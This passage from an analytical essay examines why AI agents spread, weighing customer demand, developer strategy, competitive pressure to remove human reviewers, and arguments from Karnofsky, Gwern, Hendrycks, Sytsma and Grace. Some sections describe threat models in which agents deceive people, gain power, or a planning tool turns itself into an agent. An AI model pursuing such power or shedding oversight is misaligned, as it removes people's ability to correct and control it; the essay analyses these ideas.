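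Some users in China left quickly. City News Service's *OpenClaw Frenzy Fades* (2026) reported on 11 March that paid removal services had appeared less than a week after the agent went viral. The best-known fact about these users, that some who had paid for installation were now paying for removal, is based on few sales. Cao and Jiang, in *China's OpenClaw users paid to install viral AI agent*, found a Shanghai seller who charged 299 yuan, about $44, and had made a little over ten sales. A stronger sign came on 1 September, when Semafor's *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (2026) reported that a Chinese technology outlet had called OpenClaw a "relic of the past", largely because of difficult setup and token costs. Semafor also reported that the United States now had more copies running than China, which could reflect American growth as well as Chinese decline.

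Downloads point the other way. The Information reported more than 400,000 in one day during 2026, close to the record of 500,000. However, these figures count installations, and one automated system can install the same package thousands of times. Amplifying's *npm downloads* describes a week in May 2026 when the daily count for OpenAI's Codex jumped from about 1 million to between 13 and 46 million, then fell straight back. That spike was too large and too brief to have come from programmers trying Codex.

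OpenClaw's users were a small part of the market. Ma and colleagues report that it had more than 370,000 stars by August 2026. If each star stood for one regular user, OpenClaw would have had about one user for every 2,400 people who used ChatGPT each week. The true number could be several times higher and still be small next to ChatGPT's.

### Whether demand waited for better models

AutoGPT and OpenClaw offered much the same thing, and both became famous within weeks, but AutoGPT's users left sooner. O'Reilly attributes this to better models. None of OpenClaw's parts was new, but by 2026 a model could use several tools in sequence and recover from errors. METR's measurements fit this account, because models' time horizons grew from minutes to hours between the two programs. On this reading, people wanted agents all along, but the demand was not visible until agents could finish tasks.

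The main difference between OpenClaw and AutoGPT was probably capability, but OpenClaw also worked inside apps that people already had open all day. It was cheaper to run for anyone with a Claude subscription, because Anthropic let subscribers use it under their flat monthly fee until April 2026, whereas AutoGPT's users paid for each request. The models that made OpenClaw useful came from companies that had trained them for long tasks, so even this user-built agent depended on those companies' choices.

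The idea that demand was waiting for better models also can't be tested if people abandoning an agent shows that demand is still waiting and people keeping one shows that it has been met. Evidence against the idea would be cases where an agent could do the job and people still preferred advice. OpenAI's Operator is a partial example, since many people used it to look things up. But it was unreliable and stopped at every payment, so they may have wanted to buy something and settled for research.

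### What the view predicts

If customers chose agents, people should keep using them after the novelty wears off and the advertising stops. To test this, researchers can follow everyone who started using an agent in a given month and count how many are still active six months later. AutoGPT would almost certainly have failed this test in 2023. OpenClaw's GitHub stars, downloads and Reddit posts are not enough to tell whether it would pass.

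If customers chose agents, they should also be willing to pay what agents cost to run. On 5 April 2026, Claude subscriptions abruptly stopped covering OpenClaw, and users had to buy extra usage or pay by the amount they consumed. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* quotes Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, as writing that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". Steinberger complained that Anthropic had copied his popular features into its own products before the change. If that is true, users' choices shaped what a large developer built. The price change is close to a natural experiment, because it affected people who ran OpenClaw on Claude subscriptions but not those who used other models. But the affected users could switch to OpenAI or a Chinese provider, so a fall in Claude use would not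 by itself show that they were unwilling to pay.

Finally, if customers chose agents, they should grant them more autonomy as they gain experience, since someone who wants a task done doesn't want to approve every step forever. Ma and colleagues found signs of this: one user was getting his agent a phone number and a debit card, and another complained that his agent kept asking permission for things he had already told it to do. They also found that agents tended to do useful work within limits people had set beforehand. One user, for example, ran OpenClaw on a rented server to keep it away from his files. A proper test would follow the same people over months, on tasks with similar stakes, because the average number of steps users approve could fall if cautious users quit.

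## The view that developers pushed agents

Customers can choose only among products that companies offer, and the leading companies were aiming for autonomous systems years before they had agents to sell. On this view, agents became common because developers had already decided to build them and then devoted training, computing capacity and promotion to them.

### Aims that came before the market

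OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT, when it was a non-profit research company with nothing on sale. The Charter defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and committed the company to trying to build it. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported the definition on 10 April. Eight days later Clark (2018), then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, outlined the company's work to a committee of the US House of Representatives, including AI systems that could beat human champions at the video game Dota 2.

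OpenAI could not have met its goal with a chat assistant, because a system that does most paid work better than people has to carry out tasks as well as advise on them. But the Charter set no timetable for products, and for a while demand drew the company toward chat. WIRED's *Inside OpenAI's Race to Catch Up to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the team behind the original 2021 Codex model dissolved as OpenAI's attention moved to GPT-4 and then to ChatGPT. During much of 2023 and 2024, OpenAI had no dedicated coding product and gave priority to agents and to models that handle images and sound as well as text. It was pursuing agents, as its stated aims would suggest, but had neglected coding agents, the kind that customers later adopted.

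By July 2024 agents were part of OpenAI's plans. The company had shown its employees a five-level scale of progress towards AGI, which Bloomberg obtained. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) listed the levels as chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators (AI that can aid in invention) and organizations (AI that can do an organisation's work). According to PYMNTS, OpenAI placed itself at the first level and described the third as systems that could spend several days acting for a user. Sales of agents can't have prompted the plan, because plugins had already failed and Claude Code would not be released for another seven months. AutoGPT's sudden fame had, however, shown that many people liked the idea.

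Anthropic made a similar promise to investors in early 2023. AIwire (2023), citing documents that TechCrunch had obtained, reported that Anthropic was seeking $300 million and that its pitch deck said its models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy". The deck mentioned virtual assistants that would answer emails and do research. Anthropic also predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. It released Claude Code nearly two years after the pitch.

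A pitch deck is weaker evidence than the Charter, because a company raising money has reason to promise what investors want. Anthropic's investors were also betting that someone would eventually pay for automation. The deck shows that Anthropic meant to automate work before customers were buying agents, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would have planned this without expecting future customers.

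### Automating the company's own research

One motive for building agents doesn't depend on outside customers, because an agent that can do AI research would help its developer build the next model faster. In October 2025, Altman set deadlines of September 2026 for an assistant at the level of a research intern and March 2028 for a more capable AI researcher, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. The Information called an automated researcher a long-standing "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reported that by March 2026 this goal was OpenAI's "North Star" for the next few years. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, imagined "a whole research lab in a data center".

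OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) on 6 September that, by its own measurements, it had met the first deadline. It defines a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities. Even among successful tasks of four to eight hours, more than half needed a person to step in at least once.

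OpenAI gave several reasons for going further, including that automated research could make advanced AI cheaper and could help with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. In *Built for broad benefit*, the company predicted that within a few years, AI doing AI research would determine the pace of progress. But it admitted that it did not know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. It had already paused some training that summer after a security incident.

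The research deadlines came too late to explain why companies began selling agents, since Claude Code and Codex were already on sale by October 2025. But they help explain why a developer would keep improving agents even if sales disappointed. By mid-August 2026 the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices outside customers pay, so the company had become a heavy user of its own product. Much of AI research consists of writing code, running experiments and finding out why they failed, so the research motive favours coding agents and is another reason agents took hold in programming first.

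Anthropic appears to have the same motive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reviewed the prospectus the company filed in October 2026 before offering shares to the public. He concluded that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic claims it will otherwise lose to its rivals. If he is right, the research motive is partly commercial, because Anthropic wants agents that do research in order to have better products than its competitors.

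### Finding revenue to match spending on computing

AI companies must book much of their computing capacity years ahead, before they know how much customers will use. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* cites a New York Times tally that put Anthropic's agreements for computing power, chips and data centres at up to $807 billion over the coming decade, or about $81 billion a year if spread evenly. Some of the agreements are conditional, so the final bill could be lower. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion at an annual rate. Even if Anthropic spent all of that on computing, its revenue would have to grow to cover the full sum. OpenAI planned to spend $600 billion on infrastructure by 2030, according to Futurism's *Code Crimson*.

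Agents can bring in that money because they do more paid work per customer. Anthropic charges mainly by use, which it calls "pay-for-intelligence", and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that the company expects usage charges to supply most of its revenue for the foreseeable future. A customer who asks a chat assistant about one tax function pays for a short reply, while a customer who has an agent work through forty files pays for the text the model reads and writes at every step. The incentive to promote agents is weaker on a flat subscription, where heavier use raises the company's costs but not the fee.

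Agents also let a company compete for money that employers now spend on wages. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* explains that Anthropic effectively put its market at $40 trillion by estimating the value of all knowledge work done worldwide in 2025. That figure includes work no AI can do, and customers would pay for automation only if it cost less than employing people. Still, an estimate based only on people who want questions answered could not be that large.

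Growth in chat use, meanwhile, had slowed. Kantrowitz (2026) wrote in *Are AI’s Consumer Applications Hitting a Wall?* that OpenAI had missed its goal of a billion active ChatGPT users by the end of 2025. The analytics company Apptopia told him that the number of daily chatbot users had fallen in four of the previous five months. Use of Codex and Claude Code grew quickly over the same period.

This motive is the hardest of the three to separate from demand, because agents earn nothing unless customers pay for them. The push comes from companies committing to buy capacity before they have the customers to fill it. They must then find those customers, and will promote whichever product seems most likely to attract them. That product need not be an agent. OpenAI also spent heavily on Sora, its video generator. Jordamøn (2026) estimates in *No More Side Quests* that Sora cost $15 million a day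 to run at its peak. Its app earned $2.1 million in total.

### Keeping up with a rival

In March 2026 OpenAI's leaders decided to concentrate on coding and business customers. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, told employees, "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests." Mint's *OpenAI to cut back on side projects*, which carried the Wall Street Journal's report, listed Sora, the Atlas browser, a hardware device and ChatGPT shopping features as the previous year's projects. Current and former employees complained that managers had moved scarce computing capacity between teams at the last minute.

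Simo called Anthropic's success a "wake-up call". Anthropic had stayed out of image and video generation to focus on coding and business, and many programmers had spent their holidays trying out Claude Code. *Inside OpenAI's Race to Catch Up to Claude Code* put Claude Code's annualised revenue at $2.5 billion and Codex's at $1 billion. Jordamøn reports that people inside OpenAI were citing an Axios analysis of spending by companies buying AI tools for the first time, which found that 73 per cent went to Anthropic and about 27 per cent to OpenAI.

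OpenAI closed Sora and dropped ChatGPT's checkout feature on 24 March. It later wound down Atlas, moved resources to Codex, and combined the Codex and ChatGPT teams, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset*. Altman told TIME that the company had made "some missteps" in product direction and research.

This is the clearest case of a developer pushing agents, but it also supports the demand view, because a company that changes course when a rival is winning customers is responding to demand. The analyst Benedict Evans read it that way, writing in *22 March 2026* (Evans, 2026) that OpenAI was cutting back in the face of "massive enthusiasm" for Anthropic's coding tools. He saw the abandoned projects as experiments in finding a more durable product than a model that competitors could match.

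Yet the programmers whose enthusiasm worried OpenAI were responding to an earlier decision by Anthropic, which had bet on coding before it could know how many of them would pay. They did pay, and OpenAI then moved its own resources to the same kind of product, which gave customers more agents to choose from. Company strategy and customer demand influenced each other, so it makes little sense to credit the whole result to either.

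OpenAI's leaders also had their own reason for dropping video. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the debate over how far text models could go was settled and that they would lead to AGI. The decision therefore served OpenAI's old aim of building AGI as well as its need for customers. Anthropic's sales may have determined the timing of the decision more than its direction. A company with no interest in autonomous systems might have responded to the same competition with a cheaper or better chat assistant for businesses.

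### How a developer pushes

Developers' influence begins when they choose training tasks, months before a product goes on sale. Anthropic trained its models on messy, real-world codebases, according to *Inside OpenAI's Race to Catch Up to Claude Code*. A short programming exercise rewards a model for writing one correct function, but in a real project the model must also find the right file among hundreds and work with code that other people wrote years ago, as an agent does. Developers can then build these abilities into the model that everyone uses. Jordamøn reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, combined the coding strengths of a specialised Codex model with a built-in ability to operate a computer. Customers who wanted only a better chat assistant therefore got a model trained for agent work.

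Developers also choose default settings, which can raise agent use without winning new customers. Putting a chat assistant and an agent in one app makes it easy to change the default. Anthropic already had its chat assistant, Claude Code and Cowork in a single application, and OpenAI decided in March to merge ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas. The Next Web reported that employees called the merged product an agentic "super app". At the time, tasks other than coding probably made up a low single-digit share of Codex's use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to merge ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas browser* (2026). OpenAI was therefore planning to offer the agent to a general audience before many people had used it for general work.

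Once Anthropic bundled Cowork into its $20 plan, people who had subscribed for a chat assistant had an agent at no extra charge. Trying it shows that a subscriber is curious, but not that she would pay for it. Bundling therefore spreads agents faster but makes demand for them harder to measure, because subscribers pay the same fee whichever product they value.

Employers can also push their staff to use agents. The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* describes "Claudeonomics", a leaderboard Meta introduced in April 2026 to rank teams by the tokens they consumed. The leaderboard doesn't require anyone to use agents, but a team can climb it by giving an agent pointless work. OpenAI reported that nearly all its own staff used Codex, but didn't say whether it had encouraged them to. It has placed engineers with consulting firms and business partners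 to speed up adoption elsewhere. An executive who buys agents for 5,000 employees can add thousands of users with one decision. OpenAI also advertised Codex to the wider public during the Super Bowl. In Every's *How OpenAI’s Codex Team Uses Their Coding Agent*, a member of the Codex team said the advertisement surprised even him.

Developers can get a product in front of people, but they have much less control over whether it becomes part of their work. OpenAI launched an agent mode in 2025, and it reportedly lost most of its users because nobody knew what it was for, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly ditches its "side quests" strategy*. This happened even though OpenAI had one of the largest audiences of any software company.

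### Where the view departs from the demand view

If developers are pushing agents, they should keep building them after customers turn away, as OpenAI did. Outside companies' plugins failed to catch on, people used Operator to look things up, and agent mode lost most of its audience, but each time the company tried another agent. By contrast, it gave up on its video app, Sora, when use stopped growing. Sora reached the top of Apple's App Store in the autumn of 2025 and was closed within about six months. The comparison favours the push view, though not decisively. Video was expensive to run, and by 2026 Codex was growing fast enough to justify more spending on agents. OpenAI may also have expected customers to return once its models improved, which is how the demand view explains its persistence.

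Companies that serve similar customers should also differ for as long as their plans do, whereas they would converge quickly if demand alone decided what they built. OpenAI launched its new Codex within three months of Claude Code, which looks like quick convergence, but it kept spreading its computing capacity across video, a browser and shopping for most of another year. Anthropic's narrower strategy gave it a lead among the same programmers. The two companies converged after sales figures had made the difference hard to ignore, so their plans seem to have mattered most while demand was uncertain.

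If developers pushed agents, use should also fall when developers stop promoting them, remove them from a bundle or change a default. Under the demand view, most people would seek agents out anyway.

The two views differ most on what developers would do if outside customers lost interest in agents. On the demand view, developers would cut back on agents and train their models for whatever sold better, while on the push view they would keep building agents for their own research as long as they could pay for the computing. Sales of coding agents have grown strongly since 2025, so no leading developer has yet had to choose.

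## The view that competition favours agents whatever anyone intends

A third explanation is that competition favours agents whether or not customers like agency or developers plan for it. If an agent gets the same work done faster or more cheaply than a person with a chat assistant, companies that use agents will undercut those that don't, and even reluctant companies will have to follow. This argument is more than a decade older than Claude Code and began as an objection to a proposal to make advanced AI safe by never letting it act.

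### The proposal to build only tools

In May 2011 Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell was looking into the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He asked one of its supporters, the programmer Jaan Tallinn, why a very powerful AI couldn't just report its predictions and leave people to act on them (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). He compared such an AI to Google Maps, which plans a route but doesn't drive the car. He wrote that connecting the route planner to the car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

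A year later, Karnofsky (2012) argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that a tool and an agent differ by one instruction. Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, given a fixed set of data. A tool then explains that action and its likely consequences to a person, whereas an agent carries it out. Programmers can usually separate calculation from execution, so Karnofsky thought they could build an extremely capable AI that leaves out the execution. He expected them to do so by default, since practically all software could already run that way. Tools could also gain autonomy in stages, as people dropped review steps that experience had shown to be safe to skip.

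Tallinn had already raised two objections by email. One was that a programmer could easily turn the tool into an agent by adding a "main loop" that kept asking it for the best action and took that action. The other was that groups with competing systems would face great pressure to cut the time each system spent waiting for a person. Karnofsky accepted that this pressure existed but thought it didn't matter much, because the first group to switch on such a powerful system would probably win outright. He also expected people to let software act only once they were very confident that it was safe.

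AutoGPT was a main loop of the kind Tallinn had described, and hobbyists were running it within weeks of GPT-4's release, long before anyone could be confident about what it would do. Karnofsky was right that calculation and execution can be separated, but if a developer leaves execution out, anyone with access to the model can add it.

Many tasks also can't be planned fully in advance. In the sales-tax repair, the problem with the invoice page appeared only when the tests ran, so a tool working from fixed data would have had to stop and ask the programmer to run them. Karnofsky allowed his tool a few safe, predetermined ways of collecting more data, which might include running tests. But a system that runs tests, reads the results and revises its plan already does most of what a coding agent does.

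### What a person in the loop costs

The best-known reply to Karnofsky is Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay that the pseudonymous researcher Gwern first published in 2016 and later expanded. Its economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about what happens when only part of a process gets faster. Let $h$ be the share of the original time that a person's review takes, and let everything else become $k$ times faster. The whole process then speeds up by

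$$S = \frac{1}{h + \frac{1-h}{k}}$$

As $k$ grows without limit, $S$ approaches $1/h$. However good the AI becomes, the process can run at most twice as fast if review takes 50 per cent of the time, and at most ten times as fast if it takes 10 per cent. Gwern applies the 50 per cent case to high-frequency trading, where a firm that could only double its speed would lose to rivals that had removed the person. He adds that this makes disasters like the one at the trading firm Knight Capital less surprising, since people outside the loop may not understand a fault in time to stop the losses.

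The law also implies that the gain from removing the reviewer grows as the AI improves. Suppose a job takes 100 minutes, with 90 minutes of work the AI can speed up and 10 minutes of human review.

| Speed of the AI's part | Time with review | Time without review | Speed-up from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 minutes | 90 minutes | 1.1 times |
| 10 times faster | 19 minutes | 9 minutes | 2.1 times |
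| 100 times faster | 10.9 minutes | 0.9 minutes | 12.1 times |

The review takes ten minutes in every row, so a firm with good reason to keep its reviewer at first could face strong pressure to drop her a few years later, even though neither the risk nor anyone's opinion of it had changed.

That pressure is stronger where speed is worth more. A few microseconds can determine who profits from a trade, but few clients would change accountants to get a tax return ten minutes sooner. For the accountant, the cost of the reviewer's time matters more. If a ten-minute review costs $10 and the agent's work costs $1, a competitor could charge far less by skipping the review. Clients might still pay for it if they believed it caught mistakes.

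A person working with a chat assistant also does two jobs. In the sales-tax example, the programmer carried code and error messages back and forth and judged whether the repair was good. A coding agent takes over the carrying but can leave her to judge the result in a single review at the end. Amdahl's law therefore gives companies a reason to adopt agents well before it gives them a reason to stop checking the results, and the products of 2025 and 2026 mostly took over the carrying.

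Gwern expects people to stop doing the judging too, because they eventually make the results worse. He cites advanced chess, in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters let the computer do most of the playing, but still helped a good deal by choosing among its suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes, even a slip of the mouse, increasingly decided games. Players now contribute mainly by preparing openings beforehand.

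Chess shows that a person's help can go from useful to harmful while the person plays as well as ever. But a chess game has a clear result, so players could see when their own choices were losing them games. A company that removes its reviewers may not learn for years whether they were preventing anything. Gwern's other example, that human error causes the overwhelming majority of airline accidents, similarly leaves out the accidents that pilots prevented. He acknowledges that it is unclear whether a human pilot makes a flight safer.

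### An agent that can choose not to act

Gwern also gives what he calls a trivial proof that agents match or beat tools. An agent can always limit itself to giving advice, so it can do everything a tool can do and more. In symbols, let $\Pi$ be the set of ways a system could behave and $V$ the value of behaving in a given way. Then

$$\Pi_{\text{tool}} \subseteq \Pi_{\text{agent}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{agent}}} V(\pi) \ge \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{tool}}} V(\pi)$$

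The mathematics is sound, but it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool. Gwern adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and a long enough horizon to make up for what it loses by exploring. The agents customers can buy may act when they should ask.

Suppose a traveller values the time an agent saves her on a booking at $5, and one booking in fifty is for the wrong date on a non-refundable $400 ticket. If she would have caught the mistake herself, the agent's errors cost her an average of $8 per booking, and she is better off with a tool that only advises her. At one wrong booking in two hundred, the average loss is $2 and the agent is worth using. For a programmer who can undo a bad change for $4 worth of her time, the higher error rate costs an average of 8 cents per change. An agent therefore beats a tool when the time it saves is worth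 more than the combined cost of its errors, the checking it needs and any liability for the harm it does. The proof leaves out these costs, which vary enormously between kinds of work.

A second AI system can check the first one's work, but it can catch only the mistakes it doesn't make itself. If it caught nine of every ten wrong bookings, the traveller's average loss would fall from $8 to 80 cents. But if half of the wrong bookings came from an ambiguous date that both systems misread, it could catch at most the other half, and the average loss would be at least $4, almost as much as the value of the time saved. Software tests are a better check because a person often wrote them before the agent started work, so its misunderstandings don't affect them. Automated checking does much less for liability. It can make harm rarer, but somebody still has to pay for the harm that remains, and whoever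 does will include it in the price.

Human review is also an imperfect standard for judging agents. Gwern cites Stuart Armstrong's point that a tool's summary may leave out the one drawback that matters to the person reading it. The more people trust a tool, the less carefully they check its answers before acting on them. A traveller who approves every suggested flight without looking at the date is exposed to the same errors as one who uses an agent, but still has to approve each booking.

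Gwern concedes that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the danger of many systems failing together may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, though he thinks the pressure to adopt them will always be there. He predicts that buyers will prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse". Whether they are considerably worse for a given kind of work depends largely on how damaging their errors are.

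### Learning by acting

Gwern gives more weight to a different claim, that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that chooses its own data can learn from far fewer examples than one that receives them at random. For example, a system might need to find the temperature at which a glue fails, somewhere between 0 and 100 degrees. If it tests random temperatures, it needs on the order of a thousand tests to find the point to within a tenth of a degree. If it chooses each temperature to halve the remaining range, it needs only ten, because ten halvings divide the range into $2^{10}$, or 1,024, parts. In general, the number of examples can fall from roughly $1/\varepsilon$ to roughly $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable error. Gwern cites that result for a toy problem, and in real problems a test can rarely rule out half the remaining possibilities each time.

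His larger examples come from reinforcement learning. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that no human game had contained. The problem is harder for a robot arm, because random movements would almost never produce a successful grip, so a dataset of them would contain almost nothing to learn from. The arm has to try its best guess, see what happens and try again.

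A commercial example is YouTube, which moved from predicting the next video a viewer would watch to using a reinforcement-learning system that accounted for the later effects of its recommendations. The research's lead author called it "the largest single launch improvement in YouTube for two years".

However, Gwern uses "agency" much more broadly than people do when they compare Claude Code with a chat window. He includes the attention mechanism, by which a neural network gives more weight to some parts of its input, and programs that search for better network designs. A developer can use all of these in training and still sell a product that only gives advice. A Go program that has played itself millions of times can recommend a move and let the player place the stone. The learning argument therefore strongly supports training AI through action, but gives less support to letting it act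 on a customer's behalf.

Products that act have an advantage for training because they produce a record of what worked. A coding agent runs the tests after its repair, while a chat assistant that suggests a repair may never receive the results. If customers let developers train on those records, a company with a popular agent could improve its models faster than one that sold only advice.

Gwern thinks a popular tool ends up in such a loop anyway, and uses Karnofsky's own example, Google Maps. So many drivers follow its suggestions that the traffic changes, and the changed traffic becomes new data for the program. Google has reason to keep adjusting the product to increase its use. Gwern calls the result a "secret agent". But the loop includes Google's managers, who decide what to optimise and can change their minds, so the example is weak evidence that the software itself has acquired a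 goal.

### From one buyer to a whole market

Gwern's arguments mostly explain why a particular buyer would choose an agent. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition would lead people to make this choice even if they didn't want to. He thought AI systems would meet Lewontin's three conditions for selection, and expected competition among corporations and militaries to favour AI agents that automate human roles. He also expected the successful agents to deceive people and gain power, which is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

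On this view, a manager can require a person to make every decision only until a competitor without that rule takes her customers. Hendrycks did not consider the outcome inevitable. He proposed limiting what agents can do, designing their motivations carefully and building institutions that reward cooperation.

This kind of selection fits the companies that buy agents much better than the few that develop them, because the buyers include many thousands of software firms, accountants and retailers, and some fail every year. If competition is forcing agents on people who don't want them, buyers that refuse agents should lose ground to similar firms in the same trade, though a few years is a short time for that to happen.

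Gwern's closest example of an organisation that gave in to competition despite its stated wishes is the American military. He writes that the Pentagon insisted it would always keep a person involved in decisions to use lethal force, while the Air Force struggled to recruit enough people to oversee its drones. He says that by 2019 Pentagon documents were discussing autonomous weapons that people could only audit afterwards. This is some evidence that competition can lead an organisation to weaken a promise. But armed forces fear defeat by an enemy, whereas a shop that loses a few sales to a rival's agent has time to wait.

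### Tool World and Agent World

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, estimated how much an economy would give up by never letting AI act alone. Sytsma, a researcher at the non-profit research organisation RAND, simulated two extreme futures from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, it can replace them and multiply. The two economies produce output $Y$ as follows:

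$$Y_{\text{tool}} = K^{\alpha}\,(A L_H)^{1-\alpha} \qquad Y_{\text{agent}} = K^{\alpha}\,\big(A\,(L_H + \omega L_{AI})\big)^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $K$ is physical capital, $A$ is the level of technology, $L_H$ is the number of human workers and $L_{AI}$ is the number of AI agents. Each agent does the work of $\omega$ people. Capital's share of output, $\alpha$, is set at 0.35. Agent World can add workers by buying more computing power, while Tool World can't add them faster than its population grows.

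Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. Agent World grew by an average of 5.8 per cent a year and Tool World by 2.0 per cent. By 2045 the average Agent World economy was about 3.6 times the size of Tool World's, rounded down to three times in the summary.

A few runs with explosive growth account for much of that difference. They raise the average ratio above the roughly 2.1 that twenty years of growth at 5.8 and 2.0 per cent would produce. The median growth rate in Agent World was 4.6 per cent, which over twenty years gives an economy about 1.65 times the size of Tool World's. Tool World did better in about 2 per cent of runs, because the agents were inefficient and computing power was scarce.

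The size of the gap also depends on how the model defines a tool. In Tool World, AI raises output only by helping researchers find new ideas, and it makes each researcher at most 1.9 times as productive. An accountant who finishes twice as many invoices with a chat assistant would add nothing to output unless the assistant also led to new ideas. As a result, tools add only 0.2 percentage points to the 1.8 per cent growth the model projects without AI. A more generous treatment of chat assistants would narrow the gap.

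In Agent World, by contrast, an agent is a perfect substitute for a worker and does the work of one to ten people, or of one to twenty researchers. Sytsma assumes that developers have solved the safety problems and that displaced workers cause no disruption, because he wanted an upper bound on the benefits. He acknowledges that studies of current AI suggest it complements human labour, which is closer to Tool World. The results depended most on how many agents a unit of computing power can run. He calls estimates of this number highly speculative and varies it over a thousandfold range.

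Sytsma's model describes an incentive that might exist, but doesn't measure whether companies have felt it. It has no competing firms or customers choosing between products, and it covers a single economy, so no country can fall behind another. A gain in national output isn't the same as a gain for the company that adopts agents. Gains were largest when agents made up at least 90 per cent of researchers, and small when they made up less than a quarter. A company deciding in 2026 whether to give agents to a few of its staff can't count on anything like 3.8 points of extra growth.

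In Sytsma's model, Tool World would be the better choice through 2045 if its safety and other benefits were worth at least 1.2 to 2.8 years of current output, depending on how much a society dislikes risk. He considers that a low bar if the danger is human extinction. A government could weigh the benefits against the lost growth for everyone, but a company that gave up agents on its own would bear the whole cost and share the benefits with the rest of the world. Competition could therefore push companies towards agents even if most people would prefer Tool World.

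### Gwern's predictions after 2023

Gwern was right about the direction. ChatGPT began as the kind of tool Karnofsky had expected, and within three years all the leading developers were selling agents. Agents also succeeded first in programming, as one would expect from Amdahl's law, since automatic tests let the machine do checking that would otherwise take a person's time.

His prediction that buyers would systematically prefer agents had not come true by 2026, when far more people still used chat than agents. Many of them wanted only an answer, not a task done, so an agent had little to offer them. For errands such as shopping, agents may have been "considerably worse", an exception his prediction allows. But that exception makes the prediction hard to disprove unless someone decides beforehand how much worse counts as considerable.

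Developers reached agents by a different route from the one most of Gwern's essay describes. He wrote that a tool AI trained on a fixed dataset "cannot lift itself up by its bootstraps" and needed to explore to improve. But GPT-3 and GPT-4 gained their general ability mainly by predicting text that people had already written. In a later addition to the essay, Gwern wrote that he had thought the danger of agent-like behaviour inside a tool was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after training only on text. Developers then used reinforcement learning to make later models better at long tasks, an order similar to AlphaGo's, with imitation first and practice second. Gwern's account of learning fits the practice stage much better than the imitation stage.

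The change also came in small steps that people chose. One commenter on *Tools want to become agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had wondered how to stop people from making a tool more of an agent bit by bit, because each bit seemed like a good idea at the time. The history of ChatGPT looks more like that than like the more dramatic route the post itself suggested, which wasn't needed. In the post's scenario, someone asks a very capable planning tool for the best way to achieve almost any goal, and its best plan might be to turn the tool itself into an agent, since the AI would be its owner's most effective resource.

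Nobody has yet tested the claim that competition overrides what companies intend. OpenAI's turn to coding agents doesn't test it, because the company had long wanted to build autonomous systems. A proper test would be whether a leading developer that sold only advice, with models as good as its competitors', kept its customers. No such developer existed by October 2026.

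## The view that buyers want results under control, not agency

Customers, developers and competition may all have favoured agents without anyone wanting agency for its own sake. A firm that hires a bookkeeper wants correct accounts. It limits what she can spend, keeps a record of her payments and knows who is responsible for mistakes. It would sack her if she decided the firm was in the wrong business and began moving money to change that. If firms buy software the same way, the market rewards agents that finish a defined job and stop, and drives out any that pursue their own goals.

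Several writers have reached this conclusion in different ways, arguing from the harm caused by overreach, how developers train models, how AI work divides into services, or how slowly organisations change. If any one of these arguments is wrong, the others could still hold.

### How much goal-seeking a buyer wants

Katja Grace's essay for the research group AI Impacts, *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), looks for holes in the argument that advanced AI threatens humanity's survival. One premise is that economic pressure will make AI systems goal-directed. Grace accepts part of this, because a system that can work out how to reach a given objective spares its owner that work. But she treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. A thermostat has a little of it, and a thermostat that also controls the windows has slightly more. A far more goal-directed system would keep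 the room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research, influencing its owner's culture and building a mining empire.

Few people buying a thermostat want one that would build a mining empire to control the temperature. If buyers can't state exactly what they want, a system that pursues their stated goal to the limit will give them unpleasant surprises long before it can threaten the world. Grace therefore expects the market to favour a level of agency that gets users much of what they want without side effects that outweigh the benefits. She adds that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways.

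In a 2023 talk, *Will AI end everything?*, Grace used the example of a wedding planner. The client wants help with flowers and music, but she doesn't want the planner to fix her family's problems so that the seating plan works better. Grace concluded that economic forces push away from zero agency but also from very high agency.

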